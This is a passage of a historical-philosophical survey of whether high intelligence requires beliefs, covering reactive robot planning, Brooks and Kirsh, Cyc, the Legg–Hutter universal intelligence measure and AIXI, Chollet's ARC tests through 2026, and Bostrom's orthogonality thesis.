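Dennett had responded to an early version of Block's paper by proposing to change the behaviourist definition so that a system would count as intelligent if it could reply sensibly by a method that avoids this exponential growth. Block answered that the change concedes his point, since it sets a condition on what happens inside the system. He also doubted that it would exclude every unintelligent machine. A computer might simulate a person's particles, neurons or psychology, and the second hour of simulation need not take more work than the first. Block thought it arguable that such a computer would have no thoughts of its own.

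A computer that simulates someone's psychology would not clearly lack a structured belief system, because it needs an up-to-date description of what the person believes and must use that description to work out what they do next. Of the machines Block described, only the table clearly solves problems without anything like this. The table shows that high problem-solving intelligence without structured beliefs is logically possible, but Shieber's calculation rules out the table as a way to build such a machine.

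### Stored reactions for robots

Robot engineers faced a similar choice between storing answers and working them out, and whatever they chose had to fit in real memory. In one approach, described in *Reasoning and Planning In Dynamic Domains* (Georgeff, Lansky and Schoppers, 1987), a mobile robot's control system explicitly represented its beliefs, desires and intentions so that it could reason about them.

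In the same year, Marcel Schoppers's *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (1987) proposed a very different design. A classical planner, like the General Problem Solver, works out a sequence of steps from one starting situation to the goal, and an unexpected event can make that sequence useless. Schoppers's planner starts with only the goal and prepares a suitable reaction for every situation that might arise. The robot senses its situation, carries out the stored reaction and then senses again. In one example, a robot stacks toy blocks while a baby wanders about knocking them over.

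The robot needs no beliefs about the future to follow such a plan, but the planner that writes it needs a description of what each action does. The knowledge of cause and effect is therefore outside the running robot, just as the intelligence of Block's machine is outside the machine. Schoppers (1989), in *Representation and automatic synthesis of reaction plans*, described the planner's contributions as advice to the part of the system that acts, which could usually find something to do without advice but might act too late or quite wrongly.

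Ginsberg (1989), in *Universal Planning*, objected that such plans would be far too large. He defined a universal plan as any function that assigns an immediate action to every possible situation, which is a policy in the sense of the grid example. Suppose a robot has *n* binary sensors and *a* actions that it can switch on or off. The sensors can give 2^*n* readings, and for each reading the plan picks one of 2^*a* combinations of actions. The number of possible plans is therefore (2^*a*)^(2^*n*).

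Ginsberg compared this with the number of circuits that could store a plan. A circuit has g logic gates, each of which has two inputs and is one of 16 types. Each gate input and each action switch can take its signal from any of the g gates or n sensors, so there are at most 16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a) circuits. Each plan needs a different circuit, so there must be at least as many circuits as plans, which means g must grow roughly in line with 2^n.

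A robot with 30 sensors has 2³⁰ possible readings, or about a billion. Ginsberg's formula implies that even if the robot has only one action, a typical plan needs about 20 million gates, rising to about 15 billion with 40 sensors. Allowing slightly wrong actions, such as moving 1.5 inches instead of 1.6, saves few gates because the circuit must still decide whether to act at all.

Ginsberg illustrated the problem with nine blocks that a robot has to stack to spell "fruitcake". The blocks have more than 9!, or 362,880, possible arrangements. If the baby keeps moving the first block, he added, a person might carry both blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom, and the best choice may depend on whose baby it is. Ginsberg doubted that anyone could compress such varied relevant facts into a small circuit.

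He accepted that robots could store reactions for the likely situations, and that approximate plans suited fast activities such as walking or playing a video game. For everything else, he wanted a robot to observe and reason before acting. He also saw that his argument could count against the planners he favored, since a computer running a planner is also a collection of gates. He hoped that the argument would not apply to planners, because the world is fairly predictable and people manage to work out what to do in it.

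### A block-stacking program with 152 gates

David Chapman used that concession in his reply, *Penguins Can Make Cake* (1989). He and Philip Agre had written Pengi, a program that played a penguin video game without making plans. Chapman pointed out that Ginsberg had counted arbitrary functions. The same argument would make vision impossible, because a picture has many pixels and an arbitrary function of them needs an exponentially large circuit. Real tasks are regular, and a well-designed system can use the regularities to stay small.

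To prove the point, Chapman spent a day writing a program called Blockhead, which shares only its name with Block's machine. It copies a stack of labelled blocks. His demonstration used 45 blocks, which can be arranged in about 10⁵⁶ ways, and the program acts correctly in all of them. Its central circuit has 152 gates.

Blockhead moves a few markers over an image of the scene and can detect only what lies under them. To find the bottom of the stack to copy, it puts a marker on any block, moves it down to the table, and jumps it to the right until there is nothing further. It reads the label on the bottom block and places a second marker on another block with the same label. It uses a third marker to find the top of any blocks stacked on this one, and moves them to the table one by one. It then puts the chosen block in place and moves the first marker up one block. It repeats these steps until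 the first marker reaches empty space, which means the copy is complete.

Chapman stressed that Blockhead has no world model. When the program digs out a block, it does not matter which blocks lie on top, so it never records them. A planner that listed every block's position would have to distinguish a vast number of situations that call for the same action. This is good evidence that a machine can do well on a task with very many situations without describing most of them.

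Blockhead does keep some information. One marker stays on top of the growing copy, and the program uses it to decide where the next block goes. That marker stands for a fact about the scene and guides action, so it is at least close to a belief in the representational sense. The program doesn't need to store the other facts because the scene is always visible. Chapman also simplified the visual system, which read block positions directly from the simulation instead of working them out from pixels.

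Chapman acknowledged that Pengi handled only one domain, did not improve with practice, and could not recognize certain kinds of new situation. He wrote that its design was good for getting about in the world but "not good at solving problems". Planners had the reverse weakness, and he thought combining the two, as they then stood, was useless. Many robot builders disagreed and spent the 1990s combining them. A typical design had quick reactions at the bottom, a planner at the top, and a layer between them that switched the reactions on and off.

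Stored reactions use memory to save time. Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, defended using more memory this way, but without going to the extreme. Ginsberg (1989), in *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, then distinguished plans that specify an action for every situation from stores that cover only some situations and mainly keep the results of earlier planning.

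Jonsson and Bäckström later showed, in *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (1996), that no universal plan for planning problems in general can be small, fast and complete, unless a widely accepted conjecture in complexity theory is false. A plan is small and fast if its memory and computing time grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, and complete if it eventually reaches the goal whenever the goal is reachable. Their proof turns hard logic puzzles into planning problems, so that a small, fast and complete plan would also solve the puzzles quickly.

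Either of the two limits is easy to meet if we give up the other. A huge decision tree, which resembles Block's table, can give the right action quickly. A small planning program with a model of what actions do can instead work out a shortest plan at every step, carry out the first action, and start again, though it may take extremely long.

Ginsberg was therefore right that stored reactions cannot cover every planning problem compactly. But Jonsson and Bäckström's proof applies to any small and fast mechanism, including one with explicit beliefs, so it gives no reason to think that beliefs would remove the difficulty. If a task is regular enough to allow a compact solution, we still have to look at particular machines to see what their solutions contain.

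### Brooks's layered robots

Rodney Brooks at MIT built such machines and tested them in ordinary offices. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) he argued that AI researchers had been solving artificial problems, because they gave their programs neat descriptions of the world that no sensor could supply. He proposed building complete but simple creatures first and adding abilities one at a time. He also noted that insects appeared about 450 million years ago and humans only in the last few million years. He took this as a sign that moving and surviving in a changing world are the hard part of intelligence and that reasoning came fairly easily afterwards.

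The bottom layer of one of his robots, Allen, kept it from hitting things. A ring of sonar sensors measured the distance to nearby objects, and the robot moved as if each object pushed it away. A second layer made the robot wander by choosing a new random direction every ten seconds or so. A third detected distant places and steered toward them. It overrode the wandering, while the bottom layer still prevented collisions. Each layer connected sensors to motors through simple circuits with a few internal states. No layer wrote to a central description of the office, and no central program chose between goals.

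Another robot, Herbert, collected empty drink cans. Its arm began to reach when the wheels stopped turning, without receiving any message that a can was near, and its hand closed when something broke a beam between its fingers. No single part of the machine contained a belief that a can was there or a desire to pick it up. An observer would naturally describe Herbert as having both, and in the interpretive sense may be right.

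Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model. A robot that can look again whenever it needs information has less need to remember it. Brooks accepted some forms of inner representation, although his title suggests otherwise. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* (2020) reprints his complaint that critics had misread him. He had rejected the traditional schemes of AI and explicit representations of goals, but he allowed "representations which are partial models of the world". He was therefore closer to denying that intelligence needs a central, structured belief system than to denying that it needs any beliefs. Theorems published from 2025 onward address how much of a world model a capable agent must have.

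### Kirsh on tasks that need concepts

The philosopher and cognitive scientist David Kirsh answered Brooks in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (1991), published in the same volume of *Artificial Intelligence*. He described the claim at issue as the view that 97 per cent of human activity needs no concepts. A creature with a concept, in his sense, can recognise a property that several things share and consider whether something else might have it too. Someone with the concept "red" can think that an apple is red and that paint might be red too. Kirsh allowed that a machine could have this ability without containing anything like words or sentences.

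He thought Brooks's method would go surprisingly far. In a jigsaw puzzle, a player can tell whether a piece fits by looking at its edge or trying it out. A correct placement never spoils a later one, so the player doesn't need to plan. A robot could likewise find a doorway by detecting two corners in the right arrangement, without recognising the door as an object. The method works when the robot can sense enough clues at the moment it acts and mistakes are easy to undo.

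Kirsh listed five kinds of activity where it should fail:

- dealing with other agents, whose behaviour one has to predict
- preparing for events beyond the reach of the senses
- following advice or a recipe, or carrying a strategy over from another situation
- solving problems, such as making room for a pot in a full refrigerator
- creative activity, including much of language

Even making tea involves several of these. Reflexes are enough for pouring and stirring, but not for working out how many cups to bring. The host has to match the water, cups and biscuits to the number of guests, and load the tray so that it can be carried to the parlour without spilling.

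Another of Kirsh's arguments concerns the lookup table. To pick up an unfamiliar object, a machine must allow for its shape, weight, hardness and texture. It could store a grip for every combination, but the table would be enormous. Or it could work out properties such as the centre of mass and calculate a grip from them. Kirsh did not consider these intermediate results concepts, since a creature may be unable to think about them in any other setting, but they still carry information that applies to many objects. A description in terms of shape and weight applies to both a drink can and a coffee cup, while a circuit that recognises the can by a streak of red is no help with the cup.

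Kirsh defended belief systems most directly when he discussed how machines recover from failure. If the usual fixes do not work on a broken radio, a good repairer reasons about what could cause the fault, because the same symptom can call for different repairs. A robot made of simple circuits would need a vast number of internal states to cover all the cases. Kirsh added that only a designer who used concepts could generate those states systematically. The designer would then have done the conceptual reasoning before the robot was switched on, just as the programmers of Block's machine had used their intelligence before it ran.

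Kirsh's examples make it very plausible that a flexible household robot must store general information and combine it in new ways, but they do not prove that it must do so with separate beliefs. He argues largely that it is hard to see how else a machine could manage, and that may only reflect designers' lack of imagination. For instance, he assumed that engineers would have to tune each circuit to its task by hand, an assumption later made doubtful by programs that learned without being given a model.

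### Lenat and Feigenbaum's millions of facts

In another essay in *Foundations of artificial intelligence*, Kirsh (1991) asked whether knowledge and conceptualisation are central to AI. Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum answered with an emphatic yes in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1991), published alongside the papers by Brooks and Kirsh. They argued that a program can perform a complex task well only if it knows a great deal about the world it operates in.

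Lenat and Feigenbaum took their evidence from expert systems, programs that apply hundreds of rules supplied by specialists. These programs did well in a narrow field and failed absurdly outside it. In one of Lenat's examples, a program for diagnosing skin diseases receives a description of a rusty car and outputs a diagnosis of measles. He and Feigenbaum thought people avoid such mistakes by falling back on more general knowledge, for example that cars do not catch diseases, or by drawing analogies with distant subjects.

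They therefore proposed to write down millions of everyday facts that encyclopedias leave out, such as that a parent is older than their child. Lenat had started this project, Cyc, in 1984. People would first enter knowledge by hand. Once the program had enough, it was to learn mainly by reading, and eventually to make discoveries through its own research.

Cyc was close to a full structured belief system. An editor could change each statement separately, and an inference program drew conclusions from many statements together. But Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that a very large body of knowledge needs to be consistent only locally, within the part relevant to the task. Cyc could accept that vampires exist in a story about vampires and deny it elsewhere. The strongest supporters of explicit belief in this debate had therefore given up one demand that philosophers often make of a rational believer,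 that all its beliefs be consistent.

### What the machines went on to do

Brooks's robots moved reliably in untidy places, as promised. iRobot, a company he co-founded, began selling the Roomba vacuum cleaner in 2002. The first models cleaned floors without a map, by moving in spirals, following walls and turning away from obstacles. They crossed some patches many times and had no record of which ones they had missed. In 2015 the company began selling models that mapped the home and cleaned in orderly rows. A robot could clean a floor without a map, but a map made it more efficient, as the planner's map did on the grid.

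The approach did not progress from insect-like to human-like intelligence, as Brooks had hoped it would. In *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures*, he acknowledged that nothing built so far came close to what many people dreamed of. His group also began to use more of what it had first avoided. In *New Approaches to Robotics*, Brooks (1991) reported work within the approach that used representations, expectations, plans, goals and learning, though in a less centralised way than traditional AI. Maja Matarić's robot Toto, for example, recorded landmarks as it followed the walls of an office and could later find its way back to them. Its map was spread over many small units, each representing one landmark. Toto therefore had information about particular places that could change and guide its actions, which makes it a better candidate for structured belief than Allen or Herbert.

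Cyc grew to tens of millions of statements, and companies and government agencies used it for specialised tasks. It could explain its conclusions step by step, which Brooks's robots could not do. But it never became able to acquire most of its knowledge by reading, and after nearly four decades its general problem-solving ability remained far below a person's. A large stock of separate, explicit beliefs was evidently not enough by itself to produce high intelligence.

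## 2005–2007: intelligence defined as success across problems

Brooks had robots that crossed untidy offices, and Lenat had a program that reasoned from stored facts, but nobody had a scale for comparing such different machines. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, researchers at the Swiss AI institute IDSIA, proposed one briefly in 2005 and at length in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which based the scale on psychologists' definitions of human intelligence.

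Legg and Hutter started with ten definitions of intelligence. Alfred Binet, who developed the first modern intelligence test in 1905, described it in terms of good sense and adapting to circumstances. W. V. Bingham called it the ability to solve new problems, and Robert Sternberg called it skill at achieving whatever one wants in life. These definitions all involve a person who acts in an outside world and can succeed or fail there. Many also stress learning, which matters only if that world can surprise the person. Legg and Hutter condensed the definitions into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

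Other definitions list human mental abilities. One statement, signed by 52 experts, includes reasoning, planning and abstract thought. Legg and Hutter instead treated intelligence as the effect of such abilities, and added that abilities people lack might have the same effect. Their definition therefore does not rule out a capable machine without beliefs. It also counts knowledge only if the agent can use it to achieve something. By contrast, a 1921 definition equates intelligence with knowledge, which means a library might be intelligent.

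### The formula

Legg and Hutter describe every task as an exchange of signals. In each round, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. People train dogs with treats in the same way, without having to explain the task.

In one of their examples, an agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and earns a dollar each round it is right. With fair coins, one head is the most likely result, so an agent can't do better than always guessing one. If the coins are biased, an agent that keeps count of the results can notice this and change its guess. Keeping information about the coins therefore helps only if they might be biased.

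The score of an agent is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ,π)

- π (pi) is the agent's policy, which here gives the probability of each action after any history of signals.
- μ (mu) is an environment: a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history.
- Σ (sigma) means that we add up the results for all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never total more than 1.
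- V(μ,π) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score, its "universal intelligence".

K is called Kolmogorov complexity. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A long random string usually can't be printed by a program much shorter than the string itself. The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, so the formula needs a fixed "reference machine", an idealised computer that can run any program.

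The weights have to be unequal because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. An intelligent person asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. A complex environment can still be very easy, for example if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

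The formula contains no condition on what happens inside the agent. Two agents that would act alike after every history get the same score, even if one reasons from beliefs and the other reads its actions from a list. Legg and Hutter accepted this when they discussed Block's machine, saying they would count a gigantic table of answers as highly intelligent if it really solved a huge range of problems, however absurd the method. They likewise replied to Searle that understanding matters to them only if it measurably affects performance.

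### A fixed table and a learner with equal scores

Suppose there are only two environments, with complexities 3 and 5, so their weights are 2⁻³ = 0.125 and 2⁻⁵ = 0.03125. A fixed table lists the right actions for the simple environment and useless ones for the complex one. A learner starts with no answers and loses some reward while it finds out what works, but then does well in both.

| | Reward in the simple environment | Reward in the complex environment | Score |
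|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed table** | 1 | 0 | 0.125 × 1 + 0.03125 × 0 = 0.125 |
| **Learner** | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.125 × 0.8 + 0.03125 × 0.8 = 0.125 |

The two scores are equal, though most people would call the learner more intelligent. If someone adds the right actions for the complex environment to the table, and the first observation shows which environment the agent is in, the table scores 0.15625, more than the learner.

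With infinitely many environments, a narrow machine does much worse. Legg and Hutter ranked Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a very basic learner, because chess is only one environment, with a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing useful in the others. The learner is model-free because it chooses actions from a record of how much reward followed each action after each observation. It takes the action with the best record 90 per cent of the time and a random action otherwise.

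They then improved the basic learner in steps. One version keeps statistics on the last two rounds, so it can learn that an environment rewards alternating between "up" and "down". Another also estimates the reward two rounds ahead, so it will climb a playground slide, which brings no reward at first, because sliding down brings more than resting at the bottom. Each version generally scores higher than the one before. All of them still work from tables of reward statistics, so at least the lower part of the scale does not require a world model.

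### AIXI, the top of the scale

AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined several years earlier, has the highest possible score. The scale grew out of an ordering of agents that Hutter had constructed to fit AIXI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses the Legg–Hutter score to measure general intelligence and puts AIXI at the top of the scale.

AIXI begins with a probability for every environment that a program can describe. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, write the resulting mixture as ξ = Σ w(ν) ν, where ν (nu) is an environment and w(ν) is its weight, for example 2^(−K(ν)). After each round, AIXI updates the weights by Bayes's rule, multiplying each one by the probability of the latest signal in that environment and rescaling the results. It then considers every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

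The starting weights in the table, 0.125 and 0.03125, correspond to probabilities of 0.8 for the simple environment and 0.2 for the complex one. Suppose "left" earns a reward of 1 in the simple environment, "right" earns 1 in the complex one, and there are no other rewards. AIXI would choose "left", with an expected reward of 0.8. Suppose a light then flashes, which has a probability of 0.1 in the simple environment and 0.8 in the complex one. Multiplying each environment's probability by the probability of the flash gives 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. These rescale to one third and two thirds, so AIXI would now choose "right".

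These probabilities are credences. Each one concerns a claim about the world, that a certain environment is the real one, and together they obey the rules of probability and determine what AIXI does. Unlike everyday beliefs, each hypothesis describes an entire world, and a single observation can change all the probabilities at once. But a credence in any smaller claim, such as "the light will flash again", follows from the mixture.

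The definition of intelligence therefore requires no beliefs. The best-known ideal agent, AIXI, is defined using credences, but this does not show that an ideal agent needs them. Formally, AIXI is a policy, and any device that produced the same actions would get the same score. Mathematicians use the credences to work out which actions are best, but a machine could in principle take those actions without calculating any credences. A later universal agent, AIQI, does without a model of its environment.

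Leike and Hutter proved that a lookup table can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. They used a version of the formula in which later rewards count for less, so after enough rounds the remaining rewards add almost nothing to the score. A table can therefore store AIXI's actions up to that point and repeat one arbitrary action from then on.

The size of the table depends on how quickly rewards lose value. If each round counts half as much as the one before, the rounds after the tenth contribute less than a thousandth of the total. With two possible signals per round, a table for ten rounds needs 1,023 entries. If the value falls by 1 per cent per round, the table has to cover 688 rounds to leave out less than a thousandth, and it needs more than 10²⁰⁰ entries.

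The scale has a maximum, so "arbitrarily high" can only mean arbitrarily close to it. This maximum is below 1 because some environments give no reward whatever the agent does. Under the Legg–Hutter definition, the answer to the weakest reading of the question is provably yes, since for any score below AIXI's, some table without beliefs exceeds it. The proof does not help anyone build the table. No program can compute AIXI's actions in general, so the table's makers would face an even harder task than the team that wrote out Aunt Bertha's conversations.

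### Dependence on the reference machine

A program that is short on one computer may be long on another, so the weights depend on the reference machine. In the example with two environments, if the reference machine describes the environments in 2 and 5 bits, the fixed table scores 0.25 and the learner 0.225. If it needs 3 and 4 bits, the table scores 0.125 and the learner 0.15. Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change in this way, but expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple.

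Leike and Hutter showed that, without such a restriction, for any policy a computer can carry out, some reference machine gives it nearly the highest possible score. This holds even for a tiny lookup table or an agent that does nothing.

AIXI's own performance is just as fragile. Leike and Hutter imagined a version that starts out almost certain it will never receive another reward if it departs from a prescribed policy. As long as the agent expects at least a little reward from that policy, it never departs from it, and so never learns that this belief is false. Its score on the original scale can be close to the lowest possible. The agent's credences are coherent and it updates them by Bayes's rule, so coherent beliefs do not guarantee success either.

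The natural reply is to allow only reasonable reference machines. Leike and Hutter thought their bad examples could guide the search for one, but nobody had found an accepted criterion. Requiring that a standard computer can easily simulate the chosen machine only moves the problem to the choice of the standard computer. The reply does work against huge, irregular tables. In Leike and Hutter's construction, the description of the rigged machine includes the policy it favours, so a machine rigged for such a table needs a huge description and is easy to reject as unnatural. A machine rigged to favour doing nothing needs only a short description, so it can't be rejected for that reason.

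The score of any particular small table therefore means little until someone chooses a reference machine. This objection does not apply to the theorem about tables that copy AIXI, because the theorem holds for every reference machine.

The preference for simple environments is open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the definition. Legg and Hutter described a game in which a questioner hands over a $10 note each time the player says "yes", but will shoot the player for saying it in round 13. An intelligent player who has learned the pattern says "yes" and dies, while a less intelligent one who has missed it may survive. The score rewards whatever works best on average if simple patterns usually continue. How well it predicts success at the problems people care about depends on whether simple patterns usually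 continue in those problems too.

### A score that nobody can compute

No program can find the complexity of every environment, so nobody can calculate Υ exactly. Legg and Hutter replied that a definition need not be a practical test. They compared their definition with that of randomness. A sequence is random if it has no regularity of any kind, which nobody can fully check. But if we defined randomness as passing a fixed list of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all.

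They suggested that, in practice, researchers could estimate the score by testing an agent in a sample of environments and replace K with a computable measure that also accounts for running time. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test already did something similar for letter series. It rates "a, d, g, j" at complexity 9 (the next letter is m) and "c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d" at 14 (the next is d).

The comparison with randomness also shows how a table can get a high score on a practical test. If programmers know which environments a test contains, they can store the answers, and a fairly small table may answer everything correctly. The same table would do badly under the full definition, which covers infinitely many other environments, but nobody can test a machine on all of them. Testers therefore need problems that neither the machine nor its programmers have seen.

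### Chollet's definition by learning efficiency

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, made this requirement central in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that developers can give a program any level of skill at a task by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data. A person who plays chess well must be good at learning, because nobody is born knowing the game, but a chess program, like Block's table, may owe its skill to its programmers. For example, the 1960s program ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests, but its programmer had already worked out a general method for solving them.

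Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. The measure accounts for the range of tasks, how unfamiliar they are to the system, and how much prior knowledge and experience it needed. By this definition, a system that learns an unfamiliar game in ten minutes is more intelligent than one that needs a million practice games to reach the same level.

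A fixed table has no intelligence under Chollet's definition, because it never acquires a skill. In the example with two environments, the learner clearly beats the table, and even the table that copies AIXI falls from near the top of the scale to the bottom. Legg and Hutter's basic learner does somewhat better, but it learns slowly because it must try actions separately for every observation. The definition excludes the easiest counterexample but doesn't settle the question, because a machine that learned new skills very efficiently without beliefs would still count as highly intelligent.

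Legg and Hutter had already considered including efficiency in their definition and decided against it. They wrote that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent just because its brain is smaller. This argument concerns computing resources, while Chollet is mainly concerned with knowledge and experience. Legg and Hutter's formula also favors fast learners, since slow learners miss rewards. The disagreement is about built-in knowledge, which their formula credits in full and Chollet discounts.

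*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence consists only of that. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) objects that a definition based purely on learning efficiency assumes too much about prior knowledge and computing resources, and encourages researchers to improve learning instead of performance on useful tasks. This objection is strong when the goal is to solve problems, since a correct answer is just as useful whether a machine learned it quickly or had it all along. But no real machine can store answers to everything, so Chollet's learning-efficiency measure is a better guide to which machines could cope with new problems.

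Researchers can also exclude lookup tables directly. The score in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) divides by a quantity that differs between a lookup table and an algorithm even when their outputs match. The score therefore reflects Block's distinction, but it leaves open whether the algorithm has beliefs.

### Chollet's ARC tests in 2026

Chollet also published ARC, a set of visual puzzles that require only very basic knowledge, similar to what people may have from birth. Its successors are harder. The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It requires a system to explore small unfamiliar games, work out their rules and goals without instructions, and then win. People can solve all of the games, but the best AI systems scored below 1 per cent at the time, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

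The scoring penalises trial and error. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that each level's score is found by dividing the number of human actions by the number of AI actions and squaring the result, up to a maximum of 1. A system that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 gets 1 per cent. The article also describes a case much like the fixed table in the example. Claude Opus 4.6, using software that people had tailored to one known game, scored 97.1 per cent on that game and 0 on an unfamiliar one.

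Scores then rose quickly. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July, nearly four times the previous record. Some of that skill may have come from training rather than from intelligence in Chollet's sense, because its developers trained it after the format had become public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a private set of puzzle games, and did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way.

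By December the tests no longer separated people from the best machines. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with software that preserves its reasoning between moves. With the standard software it scored 70.3 per cent, and Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2 per cent. In the contest on the older ARC-AGI-2, four teams passed 85 per cent, up from a best score of 24 per cent a year earlier. The ARC Prize Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

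A fixed table could not have achieved these results on games that were new to it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how an earlier Astra model achieved them in September. The model wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the game and planning its moves. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. Its score rose from 62.7 to 98.6 per cent at the same reasoning setting when the software preserved its reasoning.

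Rules that represent claims about a game and guide the next move are good candidates for beliefs in the representational sense. So at least one very efficient learner appears to have used something like a structured belief system, though its success does not show that every efficient learner needs one.

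## 2012: Bostrom's suggestion that a superintelligence might have no beliefs

*The Superintelligent Will* is mainly about the goals a machine far more intelligent than any person might have. Bostrom discusses the idea of a machine without beliefs in only two sentences, as one of several answers to an objection.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom began by warning against assuming that machines will be like people. He argued that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, who seem very different to us, are very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. Even an intelligent alien would probably care about food, injury and its offspring because it had evolved, but an artificial mind need not care about any of them. McCarthy had similarly thought that programmers would have no reason to copy many human motives.

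Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could in principle have more or less any final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake. A superintelligence might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible. The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

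The objection is that high intelligence might bring true moral beliefs, and that these might motivate whoever holds them. John Danaher (2012), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality*, called it the motivating-belief objection and set it out in steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. The more intelligent an agent is, the more accurate its beliefs are, including its moral beliefs.
2. An agent with accurate moral beliefs is motivated to act on them.
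3. Accurate moral beliefs forbid some goals.
4. Therefore, the more intelligent an agent is, the less likely it is to have those goals.

If this is right, a paperclip maker that came to understand why suffering is bad would no longer want to turn inhabited cities into paperclips.

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume would have rejected the second step. He held that a belief cannot move anyone to act without a desire. For example, believing that there is water in the kitchen leads someone to go there only if they want water. Similarly, a machine might correctly believe that running its paperclip factory is wrong and keep running it, because it has no desire to avoid doing wrong. But philosophers still disagree about Hume's theory, so Bostrom described three ways the orthogonality thesis could be true even if some beliefs motivate by themselves.

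### Bostrom's three defences

The agent might have a desire strong enough to override any motivation from its moral beliefs. Danaher doubted this because he thought that moral beliefs, if they motivate at all, probably motivate very strongly. However, Bostrom needs only one possible agent whose desire for paperclips is stronger still.

Even arbitrarily high intelligence might not bring the motivating beliefs. A machine could know a great deal about metallurgy and human psychology and have no opinion about right and wrong. Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)*, also considered whether an agent needs true beliefs to get what it wants. This is a separate question, because a machine with false beliefs still has beliefs. He compared the idea with the philosopher Alvin Plantinga's argument that natural selection favours whatever helps a creature survive, which may sometimes be a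 false belief. Danaher noted that many philosophers reject this argument, and that developers would presumably try to give a machine true beliefs.

The third possibility is that someone could build a system of arbitrarily high intelligence with "no clear functional analogues to what in humans we call 'beliefs' and 'desires'". A functional analogue of a belief is a state that does the job that a belief does in a person. A system with no such states would have no moral beliefs, so no moral belief could change its goals. Danaher called this the "No-Belief Defence".

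Bostrom wrote that the orthogonality thesis might be true "if it is possible" to build a superintelligence without beliefs, and if its builders could make it pursue any given final goal. He did not claim that such a system is possible, describe a design for it, or give any reason to think that either condition holds. Danaher objected that the second condition makes the defence little more than a restatement of the thesis. He was right about the goals, since anyone who doubts that high intelligence can go with any goal will also doubt it for such a machine. But the claim that a machine could do without beliefs is not part of the thesis, so it needs its own argument.

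The only support for this suggestion in the surrounding text is Bostrom's remark that human minds are a small cluster among all possible minds. A sceptic on Arbital, a website that explains ideas in mathematics and AI, pointed out the weakness of this kind of reasoning. There are infinitely many whole numbers, but none of them has two different prime factorisations. The space of possible minds may likewise be vast and still contain no highly intelligent mind without beliefs.

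The wording also limits which sense of "belief" Bostrom can have meant. High intelligence nearly guarantees beliefs in the interpretive sense, so the suggestion is interesting only as a claim about what happens inside the machine. Even then, the word "clear" makes it fairly modest, since it might hold for a system whose inner states only vaguely resembled beliefs. In 2014, Danaher found it hard to imagine an AI with no functional analogue of belief or desire, partly because it is unclear what counts as one, but guessed that it was possible.

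### "Optimization process"

Bostrom offered "optimization process" as a more neutral name for a system of this kind. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had used the term for anything that reliably produces outcomes high in some order of preference. His example in *Optimization* (2008) was a Toyota Corolla, which has roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Almost no other arrangement of those atoms would be a vehicle, so whatever produced the car must have hit a tiny target.

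He proposed measuring the power of such a process by how unlikely it is that a random choice would do as well:

power in bits = log₂(number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the actual one)

If there are 1,024 possible outcomes and only four are at least as good as the one that occurred, the process has exerted log₂(256) = 8 bits of power. Hitting a one-in-a-million target takes about 20 bits.

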